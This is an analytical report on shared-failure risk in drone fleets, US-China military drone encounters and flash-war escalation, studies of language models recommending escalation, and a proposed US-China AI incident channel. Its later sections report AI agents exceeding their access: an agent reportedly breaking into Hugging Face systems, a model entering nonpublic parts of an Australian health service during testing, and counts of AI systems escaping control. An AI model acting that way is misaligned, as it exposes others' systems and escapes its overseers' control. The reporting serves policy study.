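Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a one-in-1,000 chance of falling on a given day. If the causes are unrelated, about one falls each day. If the drones all share one fault that strikes on one day in 1,000, they all fall on that day and none fall on the other 999. The average is the same, but only in the first case does an operator have time to find a fault while the losses are small.

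No public record describes a failure of DJI's whole American fleet. The best-documented group failures are smaller:

- **A software change.** In December 2024 two Amazon delivery drones fell within minutes of each other at a test site in Oregon. Bloomberg reported that rain had caused false readings from a sensor, which made both drones act as if they had landed and cut their motors. An earlier software update had made the sensor more prone to such errors. Amazon then stopped its drone deliveries for more than two months.
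- **Satellite navigation.** In October 2018 46 drones fell during a light show over Hong Kong's harbour. The organisers blamed jamming of GPS signals and put the damage at about HK$1 million.
- **Weather.** In July 2023 a show in Melbourne lost 427 of its 500 drones. Australian investigators found that the wind had exceeded what the drones could withstand.
- **An obstacle.** In October 2025 two Amazon drones flying one behind the other hit the same crane in Arizona.

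The Arizona accident shows that a second drone with the same software is a poor backup for the first. In each of these cases, one operator controlled the drones, and in the light shows they all flew at the same time and place. Privately owned DJI drones run several software versions, and their pilots can take over when something goes wrong. A faulty update would therefore be unlikely to bring down 96% of American drones at once, though it could still affect thousands over a few days. A manufacturer can reduce the danger by sending each update to a few drones first and waiting before sending it to the rest.

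A server failure should be less dangerous in the air. If the shared index of American flight plans stopped working, providers could not accept new plans, but drones already flying could finish their journeys. A failure of China's platform could delay applications without affecting any drone's motors. The failure would be more serious for a drone that relies on the same distant server for both steering and its lost-link procedure.

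Buying drones from more makers would limit the harm from a faulty update, but it would help much less against jamming, which can block GPS and BeiDou at once.

### Aircraft that cross borders

ICAO already sets basic conditions for flying a remotely piloted aircraft across a border. The operator needs authorisation from the country of take-off and special permission from every country the aircraft will fly over, and should normally apply at least seven days ahead (ICAO, 2025). Before a flight over the high seas, the operator must also coordinate with the air traffic authority responsible for the area.

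Newer ICAO standards require the aircraft, the remote pilot's station and the radio link to be certified together as one system. The remote pilot needs a licence, and the operator needs a certificate like an airline's. The operator must also program a lost-link procedure before departure and sign an agreement with the link provider that sets out how reliable the link must be.

Many of these standards were due to apply from 26 November 2026, the date ICAO's magazine, Uniting Aviation, gave for the part on operators. ICAO has since postponed at least some of them. Diotalevi (2025), who represents the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA on the ICAO panel, reported a delay to November 2028 to make the rules clearer and more complete. IFATCA later reported that ICAO's technical commission had recommended November 2030 for the part on operators. The airworthiness standards may be on a different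 timetable, because ICAO's slides still listed the 2026 date for them in June 2025, after Diotalevi reported the delay.

The practical cause of the delay is that in March 2026 ICAO was still finalising how these aircraft should fit into air traffic control, detect and avoid other aircraft, use their radio links and respond to interception (Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO “agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration”*). An operator's certificate is of limited use until controllers know how to handle its aircraft. In October ICAO's legal committee also called for more work on how the main aviation treaty applies to pilotless aircraft, according to ATC News' *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (2026).

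ICAO leaves the rules for small domestic drones to each country and suggests sorting flights by risk. A hobby flight needs few rules, a delivery beyond the operator's sight needs more, and a large aircraft on an international route needs the full set. Governments can notify ICAO that their national rules differ from a standard. So even once the new standards apply, they won't make the American and Chinese systems for small drones alike.

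### Which differences matter

Most of the differences are harmless because the two fleets hardly mix. The two countries share no border, and few American commercial drones fly in China, where the regulation also bars foreign drones from survey work, so China's platform does not need to exchange plans with American providers. A DJI drone will not take off near a Chinese airport but only warns its pilot near an American one. This difference does not matter either, as long as the drone's software applies the rules of the country it is in.

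The differences matter more in other countries where American and Chinese drones both fly. In Ghana and Rwanda, aircraft from the American company Zipline deliver medical supplies autonomously, and people also fly drones made by China's DJI. Local law can settle who needs permission to fly, but it doesn't change the drones' software, so two drones can be incompatible even if both operators obey the law.

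Height is easy to get wrong. DJI's app normally shows height above the take-off point, while the American standard for exchanging plans uses height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface. Suppose one drone takes off from a hill and another from a valley 40 metres below. If the first reports a height of 60 metres and the second 100 metres, they are at the same level, but a system that compared the two numbers would find a gap of 40 metres.

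Rules on giving way could also conflict. China's regulation requires drones to avoid crewed aircraft, with no exception for those that don't broadcast their position. If the United States adopts its proposed Part 108 and a company exports a drone to China without changing its software, the drone might hold its course towards a helicopter whose pilot expects it to move. This is conjecture, since Part 108 isn't in force. Regulators could prevent this by testing imported drones under local rules before approving them, and again after any update that changes how they avoid other aircraft.

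## Military drones: how an encounter could escalate and which rules apply

Most civil aviation rules don't bind military aircraft. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty behind ICAO's standards, exempts them, though governments must ensure they fly with due regard for civil traffic. Military drones can therefore fly with their transponders off, which prevents TCAS from detecting them.

No collision between American and Chinese military drones has been recorded, so the evidence comes from incidents with at least one crewed aircraft, from drones that other countries brought down, and from wargames.

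### Two collisions, 22 years apart

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese J-8 fighter intercepted an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from the island of Hainan. The fighter came close several times before the two planes collided, and the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 fell thousands of feet before its crew regained control and landed on Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the unauthorised landing.

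The two governments never agreed on the cause. China said the EP-3 had veered into the fighter, while the United States said the EP-3 had been flying straight on autopilot.

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters approached an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it, and one struck its propeller. The American operators brought the damaged drone down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and blamed the drone's sharp manoeuvring. The two countries' defence chiefs spoke by telephone the next day, and a day later the Pentagon released video from the drone's camera that showed a fighter passing close by and then a bent propeller blade. The United States did not retaliate, and its surveillance flights continued.

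The drone's loss caused a much shorter crisis, largely because no pilot died and there was no crew to detain. But the comparison is imperfect because Russia and the United States were already managing the far larger danger of the war in Ukraine, and both had practice containing incidents around it.

The closest American-Chinese case occurred in December 2016, when a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater glider that was collecting ocean data off the Philippines. Washington protested, and China returned the glider five days later.

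### More close encounters and more capable drones

Washington objects to how Chinese pilots fly near American aircraft. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the whole decade before. In one of them, in December 2022, a fighter flew within about 20 feet of the nose of an American surveillance plane. American officials said such intercepts became rarer after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Beijing objects to the presence of the American aircraft. A Beijing research group, the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, put the number of American reconnaissance flights over that sea at about 1,000 in 2023.

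Almost all the aircraft in these counts had crews or remote pilots, but that is starting to change. Two American prototypes of "collaborative combat aircraft", jet drones meant to fight alongside crewed fighters, first flew in 2025. General Atomics built one and Anduril built the other. China displayed several uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing that September, and two months later its air force released video of a GJ-11 stealth drone flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. In American tests in 2023, an AI program flew a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. These flights and displays don't show how much freedom either air force would give a drone's software near the other's aircraft.

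### An encounter between two autonomous aircraft

Suppose an American and a Chinese combat drone are flying towards each other over the South China Sea, each at 450 knots. The scenario that follows is conjecture, but none of its steps depends on either aircraft malfunctioning.

1. **Detection.** The drones detect each other 20 nautical miles apart, 80 seconds before they would meet. Neither broadcasts its position, so each has only a radar return or an infrared image to work with.
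2. **A guess at intent.** The American drone is heading towards a Chinese island base. A surveillance flight would look like this, and so would the start of an attack. The Chinese drone's software has to choose between them, although it has probably learned from very few real attacks.
3. **A manoeuvre.** The Chinese drone turns to come alongside and look for weapons, as a human pilot would.
4. **The response.** The American drone's software is set to keep a mile from other aircraft, so it dives away. The Chinese software reads the dive as an attempt to escape or to gain a firing position, and follows.
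5. **Loss of link.** In a steep turn, the American drone's wing blocks its satellite antenna. Its lost-link procedure turns it towards home, across the Chinese drone's path.
6. **The report.** An American commander learns that a Chinese aircraft closed in and the signal then stopped. A Chinese commander learns that an American drone dived near a Chinese base and then cut across the aircraft sent to inspect it.

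At the end, neither commander knows whether the cause was a blocked antenna, jamming, a collision or a missile. Since 80 seconds is long enough to send a command by satellite, someone watching only this drone could have stepped in, but a person supervising a dozen might not have noticed in time.

A human pilot could also misread the dive, but has more ways to resolve the doubt. A pilot can wave, rock the aircraft's wings, call on the radio or judge that the other crew looks more nervous than hostile. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre make a similar point in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They write that people can act on an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous system follows its programming even where that no longer makes sense. AI models have since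 become far better at interpreting broad instructions, but it is uncertain how well they would do so in a few seconds, on a drone's own computer and with poor data.

### The flash-war argument

Scharre calls the worst outcome of such encounters a "flash war", by analogy with the 2010 flash crash. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer made the same comparison in the journal *Survival* in 2017. Rival militaries' systems could react to each other faster than people could follow, as the trading programs did, and begin exchanging fire without either government having decided to fight.

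Suppose each side's response is 50% more severe than the act it answers. The tenth response is then about 58 times as severe as the original act. If software responds every two seconds, reaching that point takes 20 seconds. If an officer must approve each response and takes ten minutes, it takes an hour and 40 minutes, and any of the ten approvals is a chance to stop. If each response is milder than the act before it, the exchange dies out at either speed. Severity isn't really a number, but the example shows that whether an incident grows depends on how each side is set to respond, while speed determines whether anyone can step in. The phrase "flash war" doesn't distinguish between these two factors.

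According to Horowitz and Scharre, military thinkers in both countries have worried that combat could become too fast for humans to control. Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar". Each side may hand more decisions to machines because it expects the other to, even if both would prefer not to.

The analogy with markets overstates the risk of escalation in some ways. A sale pushes down the price automatically, whereas a drone can fire only if someone has armed it and allowed its software to shoot. A price fall can also draw in thousands of programs, while an encounter at sea may involve a handful of aircraft, which soon run out of missiles or fuel. The fighting would become a war only if it spread to ships and bases, where officers make more of the decisions. In other ways the analogy understates the risk, because nobody can pause both air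 forces or undo a missile strike.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. This was a single game in which human players imagined how future machines would behave, so it shows that the idea of a flash war is coherent but is weak evidence of how likely one is.

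### When a fault looks like an attack

Xiao warns that an AI error could look deliberate to the other government. Whether it does depends on what that government already expects, not on speed. Suppose that in a calm year, out of every 10,000 close encounters, a drone turns sharply towards a ship ten times because of a fault and once to attack. A captain who sees such a turn should put the chance of an attack at 1 in 11, or about 9%. In a crisis, deliberate attacks might become 50 times as common while faults stay as rare as before. The chance that the same turn is an attack is then 50 in 60, or about 83%, and it would be reasonable for the captain to fire.

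On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew. British investigators thought that the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The Patriot system classed the aircraft as a missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to accept that classification. People were in control throughout, which suggests that human approval is a weak safeguard when the person approving has only the machine's classification to rely on. Because Britain and the United States were allies, nobody suspected a deliberate attack afterwards.

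In a more reassuring case, on 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan, its nuclear-armed rival, before crashing. India, which also has nuclear weapons, took two days to admit the mistake. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. The accident is good evidence that governments can wait for an explanation. However, the missile carried no warhead, killed nobody and came at a fairly quiet time, so it is less clear that they would wait in a crisis.

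### Would an accident start a war?

Historians can point to very few wars that began by accident, as Tom Shugart acknowledges in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report on rules for American and Chinese drones. His nearest example is the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when false radar returns in bad weather convinced American forces that North Vietnamese boats were attacking. The United States then escalated the war in Vietnam. But Shugart adds that the defence secretary appears to have lied to Congress to advance his own agenda, so the radar error may have given leaders an excuse to do what they already wanted.

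CNAS still expects the risk between the United States and China to be higher than history suggests. An incident would probably happen near China, where Beijing might believe it was defending its own airspace and Washington might believe it was flying in international airspace. The two militaries have used their communication links far less than the Americans and Soviets did. Both also rely on missiles that work best in a surprise attack, so a government that fears it is about to be hit has a reason to fire first. This last reason matters most, because it could make war look sensible after a small incident, even to leaders who didn't want one.

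Another objection is that losing a drone does less political damage than losing a crew. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved strikes and then called them off, saying that the expected deaths were "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg gave teams of national security professionals the same crisis, except that some lost a crewed aircraft and others lost a drone. The teams that lost a drone escalated less. CNAS suggests that drones can be a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, letting a government show resolve without killing anyone.

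That benefit can encourage risk-taking. A captain has less reason to hold fire against an aircraft with nobody in it, and a government may send a drone where it would not send a crew. But governments do not always treat drones as expendable. In 2013, after Japan said it might shoot down foreign drones that entered its airspace, China's defence ministry warned that it would treat such a shooting as an act of war. The next serious collision may also be between a drone and a crewed aircraft, since CNAS thinks encounters of that kind are at least as likely as those between two drones. If a drone's error kills a pilot, the aftermath could be much more like that of the Hainan collision than that of the Black Sea incident.

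### Language models in simulated crises

Officers might use language models to summarise reports of a drone incident or suggest a reply, though the models would not normally fly the drone. Researchers have therefore tested how readily the models recommend escalation.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, describes simulations in which eight copies of one model played eight invented countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to a nuclear strike. All five models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The model most prone to this was a version of GPT-4 without the safety training that developers give to released products.

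Kenneth Payne of King's College London found something similar with much newer models. In his 2026 study *AI Arms and Influence*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of them.

The Washington think tank CSIS tested both American and Chinese models on about 400 crisis scenarios, each with a short list of possible responses, and varied which countries were involved. *Hawkish AI?* (2025) reported that DeepSeek leaned towards escalation, especially when advising the United States, Britain or France. The seven models CSIS had tested earlier, most of them American, also tended to recommend more escalation for the United States and Britain than for China and Russia, so DeepSeek's pattern is not good evidence that Chinese training made it treat Western countries as aggressive. Alibaba's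 Qwen and a small Llama model from Meta were among the most escalatory of the seven.

These tests have serious limits. A model that picks a nuclear strike from a list in a game may be imitating fiction or playing to win, and none of the three studies used classified procedures or officers who could reject the advice. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than 200 national security experts in a fictional American-Chinese crisis. The models and the experts agreed on much of the overall strategy but differed considerably on particular actions. A model's advice in a crisis seems to depend heavily on the model and the wording of the question, and an officer with a minute to decide couldn't check either.

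### The rules that exist

Three arrangements cover encounters between the two militaries, and none of them is legally binding on how an aircraft must fly.

The **Military Maritime Consultative Agreement** (MMCA), signed in 1998, commits the two militaries to regular meetings about safety at sea and in the air. It is a forum for reviewing past incidents, and officers can't use it to stop one that is under way.

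The **2014 memorandum on air and maritime encounters** sets out how crews should behave, and a 2015 annex covers aircraft. Pilots should keep a safe distance, avoid reckless manoeuvres and talk by radio. The rules set no minimum distance in feet, because the safe distance depends on the weather, the aircraft and the task.

The **Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea** (CUES), which more than 20 Pacific navies adopted in 2014, gives ships and naval aircraft standard radio phrases and signals. It also advises them not to aim guns, missiles or fire-control radar at one another.

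CNAS notes that CUES mentions uncrewed aircraft but would probably need updating for fully autonomous ones, and that uncrewed ships need new or amended agreements. The gap is clearest in the phrase "safe distance", which a pilot judges on the spot but a programmer has to define as a number. If American engineers chose 500 feet and Chinese engineers chose 1,500, an American drone that approached to 1,000 feet would comply with the memorandum by the American standard but violate it by the Chinese one. The rules on radio calls have a similar gap because they depend on someone answering.

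Agreements of this kind have a mixed record. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972, and CNAS credits it with making collisions less frequent and less severe, though Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. Chinese warships have made dangerously close approaches despite the 2014 memorandum. CNAS also doubts that any agreement would have saved the MQ-9, because the Russian pilots were interfering with it on purpose.

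### What CNAS and others would add

A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, short of arms control, that makes a rival's behaviour more predictable. CNAS argues that such measures will work best for drones if each side can check whether the other is complying. Its division of what is checkable includes these items:

| Each side can check | Neither side can readily check |
| --- | --- |
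| A drone's position, height and speed | Whether software or a remote pilot is flying it |
| Its markings and lights | When it would open fire |
| Its radio warnings and position broadcasts | Which state owns it |
| For some drones, whether it is armed | Whether it carries a nuclear weapon |

A limit on autonomy would be almost impossible to enforce, because a drone with a remote pilot looks the same from outside as one without, and a software update can turn one into the other. A rule that drones must stay 1,000 feet from other aircraft avoids this problem, since radar can measure the distance whether a person or software is flying the drone.

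CNAS proposes developing rules for drones in stages. The United States and its allies would first announce their own. American and Chinese officials would then negotiate small changes through their existing maritime talks. A fuller agreement would provide radio frequencies for contacting drones, ban blinding their navigation and collision-avoidance sensors, and keep nuclear weapons off them. CNAS also recommends zones closed to armed drones and a way to signal that an operator has lost control.

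The loss-of-control signal would help most in the encounter described above, because it would show the Chinese commander that the sudden turn was a lost-link procedure. Ships already have such a signal, two red lights that mean a vessel can't manoeuvre as it should. But a military might not want to reveal that it had lost control of a valuable drone near a rival's ships, and a government could send the signal falsely to excuse a deliberate approach. The nuclear ban also conflicts with CNAS's own advice, since CNAS lists nuclear weapons on drones among the things neither side can readily verify.

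CNAS tested its proposed measures in a tabletop exercise of a hypothetical crisis. It concludes that they might be of limited use in a full crisis, because one or both governments could set them aside to keep drones available as a smaller step in escalation. The proposals would even let either side suspend most of the rules at any time. The measures would be most useful before a crisis, for preventing the routine accident that might start one.

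Horowitz and Scharre propose an international autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Soviet-American Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules of the road for autonomous craft and could go with markings that show which craft are autonomous. One advantage of software is that it won't break a rule out of anger or bravado, as a fighter pilot might. The markings are less promising because outsiders can't check whether they are accurate.

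### Why China is wary

Chinese officials object to the American flights themselves. China holds that foreign militaries should not carry out surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast. The United States treats the airspace beyond 12 nautical miles as open to military flights. The 2014 memorandum left both positions unchanged. In Beijing's view, a rule that makes close surveillance safer also makes it easier to continue. In June 2023 Li Shangfu, then defence minister, said the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and military aircraft to stay away from waters and airspace around China. Ships and Ports' *US, China Hold Maritime Security Talks in Hawaii* reports that China repeated its strong opposition to American freedom-of-navigation operations at the MMCA talks of November 2025.

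This objection has some force. An American drone that flew safely along the Chinese coast would still be gathering intelligence, and drones make daily surveillance cheaper. But the flights will probably continue with or without rules, and China has its own interest in not losing another pilot.

China is also wary of verification. CNAS, drawing on work by the arms control scholar Tong Zhao, explains that Chinese experts tend to think inspections favour the stronger side, and some believe Washington misused them against the Soviet Union. China usually wants trust to come before verification, while Western governments hope verification will create trust. China also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones. Rules based on what radar and cameras can already detect might avoid much of the difficulty over verification, because they require no inspectors.

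### The talks of autumn 2026

Military contacts between the US and China have recovered from a low point in 2022. Beijing halted calls between senior commanders and the talks on maritime safety after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan that August, according to the South China Morning Post. By July 2026 a Pentagon official was describing communication as "stronger than it has been in years" (Robson (2026), in Stars and Stripes). But according to CNAS, China tends to treat these contacts as a reward for good American behaviour, so they may disappear just when the two sides need them.

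At the Washington summit in September 2026, which also produced the AI incident channel, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). It was apparently still unsigned in late November. Their crisis working group discussed further channels in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) mentions no signature. The Chinese defence ministry did not announce one either when it described the meeting ten days later (Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026)). On 15 November, the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post's unnamed sources, reported that disagreements within the American administration were slowing the talks.

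The MMCA session in Shanghai followed from 18 to 20 November. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) says the two sides reviewed how they had carried out the 2014 memorandum over the year and exchanged ideas for the 2027 working group. The published summary does not mention drones or autonomy. While the session was under way, Xi was at a summit with the American and Russian leaders in Shenzhen, where he was still calling for crisis communication mechanisms to be set up (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)).

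Trump and Xi also discussed military AI in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That could help stop a flash war from spreading, because a person would have to approve any large attack. It would do little to prevent one from starting, because a drone's turn towards another aircraft is not a major military operation. Neither government has published a definition of "major military operation".

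A signed memorandum would not guarantee that anyone answers a call. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it a "heroic assumption" that China's military would pick up the phone in a crisis, and added that such talks can reduce unintentional escalation but not deliberate escalation. Unintentional escalation matters a great deal for drones, and the officer who answers would need to know within minutes whether the aircraft had lost its control link.

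## Warning the other government about an AI incident

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The channel might help after a flash crash or a mid-air collision, when each government has to decide whether the other acted on purpose. It can't stop either event, because both would be over before an official could write a message. Whether it helps afterwards depends on details that are still not public, such as what counts as an incident and who answers.

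### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again in that format. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment covered only that decision and created no way to report an accident.

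Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the two meetings. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in New York.

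*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements after the Washington summit, which differ slightly. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing expected it "in November 2026".

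ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make relations more durable. Working-level contacts matter for a crisis line because someone must be on duty to answer at any hour, however well the two countries' leaders get on.

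### The exchange due in November

Neither government seems to have announced that the November exchange happened. On 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the meeting would be, and the spokeswoman referred the reporter to the responsible department, which she did not name. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical-level conversations but that "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

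A week later there was still no separate date. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public materials on who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what either side should do after an alert. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In a Caixin article on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month.

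Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Either way, no thresholds, staffing or follow-up rules have emerged. The leaders are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What counts as an incident

The two governments have not agreed on who decides whether an event is serious enough to report. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether one side can set the threshold alone, and says China insists on equal terms. China has good reason to, because if Washington wrote the definition, it could demand reports about Chinese models while leaving out American military systems. Beijing could do the same if it wrote the definition.

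The channel needs a threshold for reporting, because small incidents are common. The British research organisation CLTR counted 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, or about ten a day, according to Huxiu. An official who received all of them would soon stop reading them. If one in a hundred were serious enough to report, the channel would carry about three reports a month, few enough to read and enough to keep both sides in practice.

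Several events from 2026 would be hard to classify. In one, an AI agent, reportedly OpenAI's, got into systems at Hugging Face, an American company whose website distributes AI models. Huxiu lists the attack as typical of the period and describes the agent as acting autonomously. The US government could call this a domestic matter because both companies are American. But Chinese developers also publish their models on Hugging Face, and a break-in that altered files there could affect users in both countries. Hugging Face's response reportedly involved a Chinese open-weight model. Anyone can download and run such a model, so neither government would have had to arrange its use.

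In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered nonpublic parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. A model that did this to an Australian server could do it to a Chinese one, which is a reason to report such an incident early, before any damage occurs.

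The channel is least suited to the most alarming case. According to a CNN report retold by Huxiu, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot in spring 2026 to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report wrongly described the ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson claimed not to know of the incident.

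There was no obvious point at which the Americans would have used an incident channel. While they believed the report, they thought they were dealing with a dangerous cargo, not an AI incident. By the time they learned the report was wrong, they had cancelled the operation, and telling Beijing would have revealed how close they came to boarding a Chinese ship. Huxiu suggests that the episode led to the agreement, noting that CNN's story appeared two days before the New York talks. Neither government has connected the two, and the dates alone are weak evidence.

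Another gap is automated systems that aren't AI models. EconoTimes reports that Bessent described the channel as a way to notify the other government of a serious incident involving a country's "SI models". The liquidation engines in the October 2025 crypto crash followed fixed rules, and a drone that loses its link may simply fly a preset route. Officials could lose the hour when a warning would be most useful while they establish whether AI was involved. A threshold based on effects would avoid this delay. Each government would report any automated system under its control that had done something the other was likely to notice and misread.

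### Three designs for the channel

Godek and Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, propose the most complete design in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They want a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying the other side and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, with separate arrangements for civilian and military matters.

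Suppose a Chinese manufacturer discovers that its latest update makes drones land without warning in heavy rain. Under this design, officials would already have agreed how serious such a fault is. China would send a notice in a standard form, American operators would ground the affected drones, and the two sides would later check whether the notice had arrived soon enough. Such a warning is probably the best use of any channel, because the fault has appeared in one country and the other still has time to avoid it. The same would apply to an LLM that misreads market data, if trading firms in both countries use it.

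Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something practical. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). However, regular meetings also give a government more opportunities to protest by cancelling, as Beijing did when it suspended the MMCA talks in 2022.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes something closer to a "red phone", a direct line for emergencies. The original Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963 carried text, which gave both sides time to translate and think. During the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to the aid of the USS Liberty, an American ship that Israel had attacked, and were not joining the war. The Soviets could see the planes moving and might otherwise have misunderstood why.

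According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice and no common understanding of how to respond. A phone line doesn't provide either, and the person who answers may be unable to explain why a trading model sold everything.

Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, suggests starting smaller, with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. He warns that distrust could hinder even these. Officials might compare how they test agents, or describe how agents have failed. This would not help during a crash, but it could give both sides a shared vocabulary and a few contacts in the other government. It is also the easiest of the designs to begin while the governments still disagree over definitions.

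Chinese proposals make many of the same points. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, proposed that the November exchange grade risks and decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It pointed out that without reports nobody can build up a record of cases or learn how the risks develop. It also called for consequences for failing to report. Neither government can fine the other, so the obvious penalty would be to withhold reports in return, which would leave both less informed.

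Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, argues that the two countries can build AI safety without first trusting each other. Abiri wants the dialogue to also cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, since an incident notice only helps after something has gone wrong. This is a sound objection to relying on the channel, but the two governments would find it harder to agree on requirements for developers. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules for AI.

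### Minutes, seconds and the time a message takes

A fast warning from one government to another might take an hour. Suppose officials need 15 minutes to work out that an automated system is responsible, 20 to get permission to tell a foreign government, 10 to write and translate the notice, and 15 for the recipient to find the right colleague. These times are illustrative and probably optimistic. India took two days to admit its accidental missile launch in 2022.

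| Event | Time from start to finish | Over before a one-hour message arrives? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everbright's unintended orders, 2013 | 2 seconds | Yes |
| Two drones meeting head-on from 20 nautical miles at 450 knots each | 80 seconds | Yes |
| American flash crash, from the start of the large sale to the pause in futures trading | 13 minutes | Yes |
| Knight Capital's faulty program, 2012 | 45 minutes | Yes |
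| Chinese quant funds' crowded exit, 2024 | Weeks | No |

Better preparation might cut the hour to 25 or 30 minutes. If leaders had approved a standard notice in advance, a duty officer could send it without waiting for permission, and a form with fixed fields would need little translation. At that speed, a warning would have reached the other side before Knight's staff stopped their program, but still too late for the flash crash or the drones.

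### A sell-off that crosses markets

These figures understate the channel's chance of working in a market crash, because American and Chinese exchanges trade at different hours. Suppose that at 2:50 p.m. on a winter afternoon in New York, trading agents read a fake headline and dump the American shares of Chinese companies. In Shanghai and Hong Kong it is 3:50 a.m. A message that takes an hour arrives at 4:50, more than four and a half hours before those exchanges open. Regulators there could learn that the headline was fake, which trades the American exchanges might cancel, and whether many of the orders came from one model.

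News of cancelled trades would be especially useful. A firm in Hong Kong might have bought the cheap American shares, planning to sell the same company's Hong Kong shares in the morning. If an exchange cancels the purchase, the firm could end up selling shares it doesn't have. Early notice would let the firm change its plans, but it wouldn't help traders in offshore futures or cryptocurrency, where prices would already have moved overnight.

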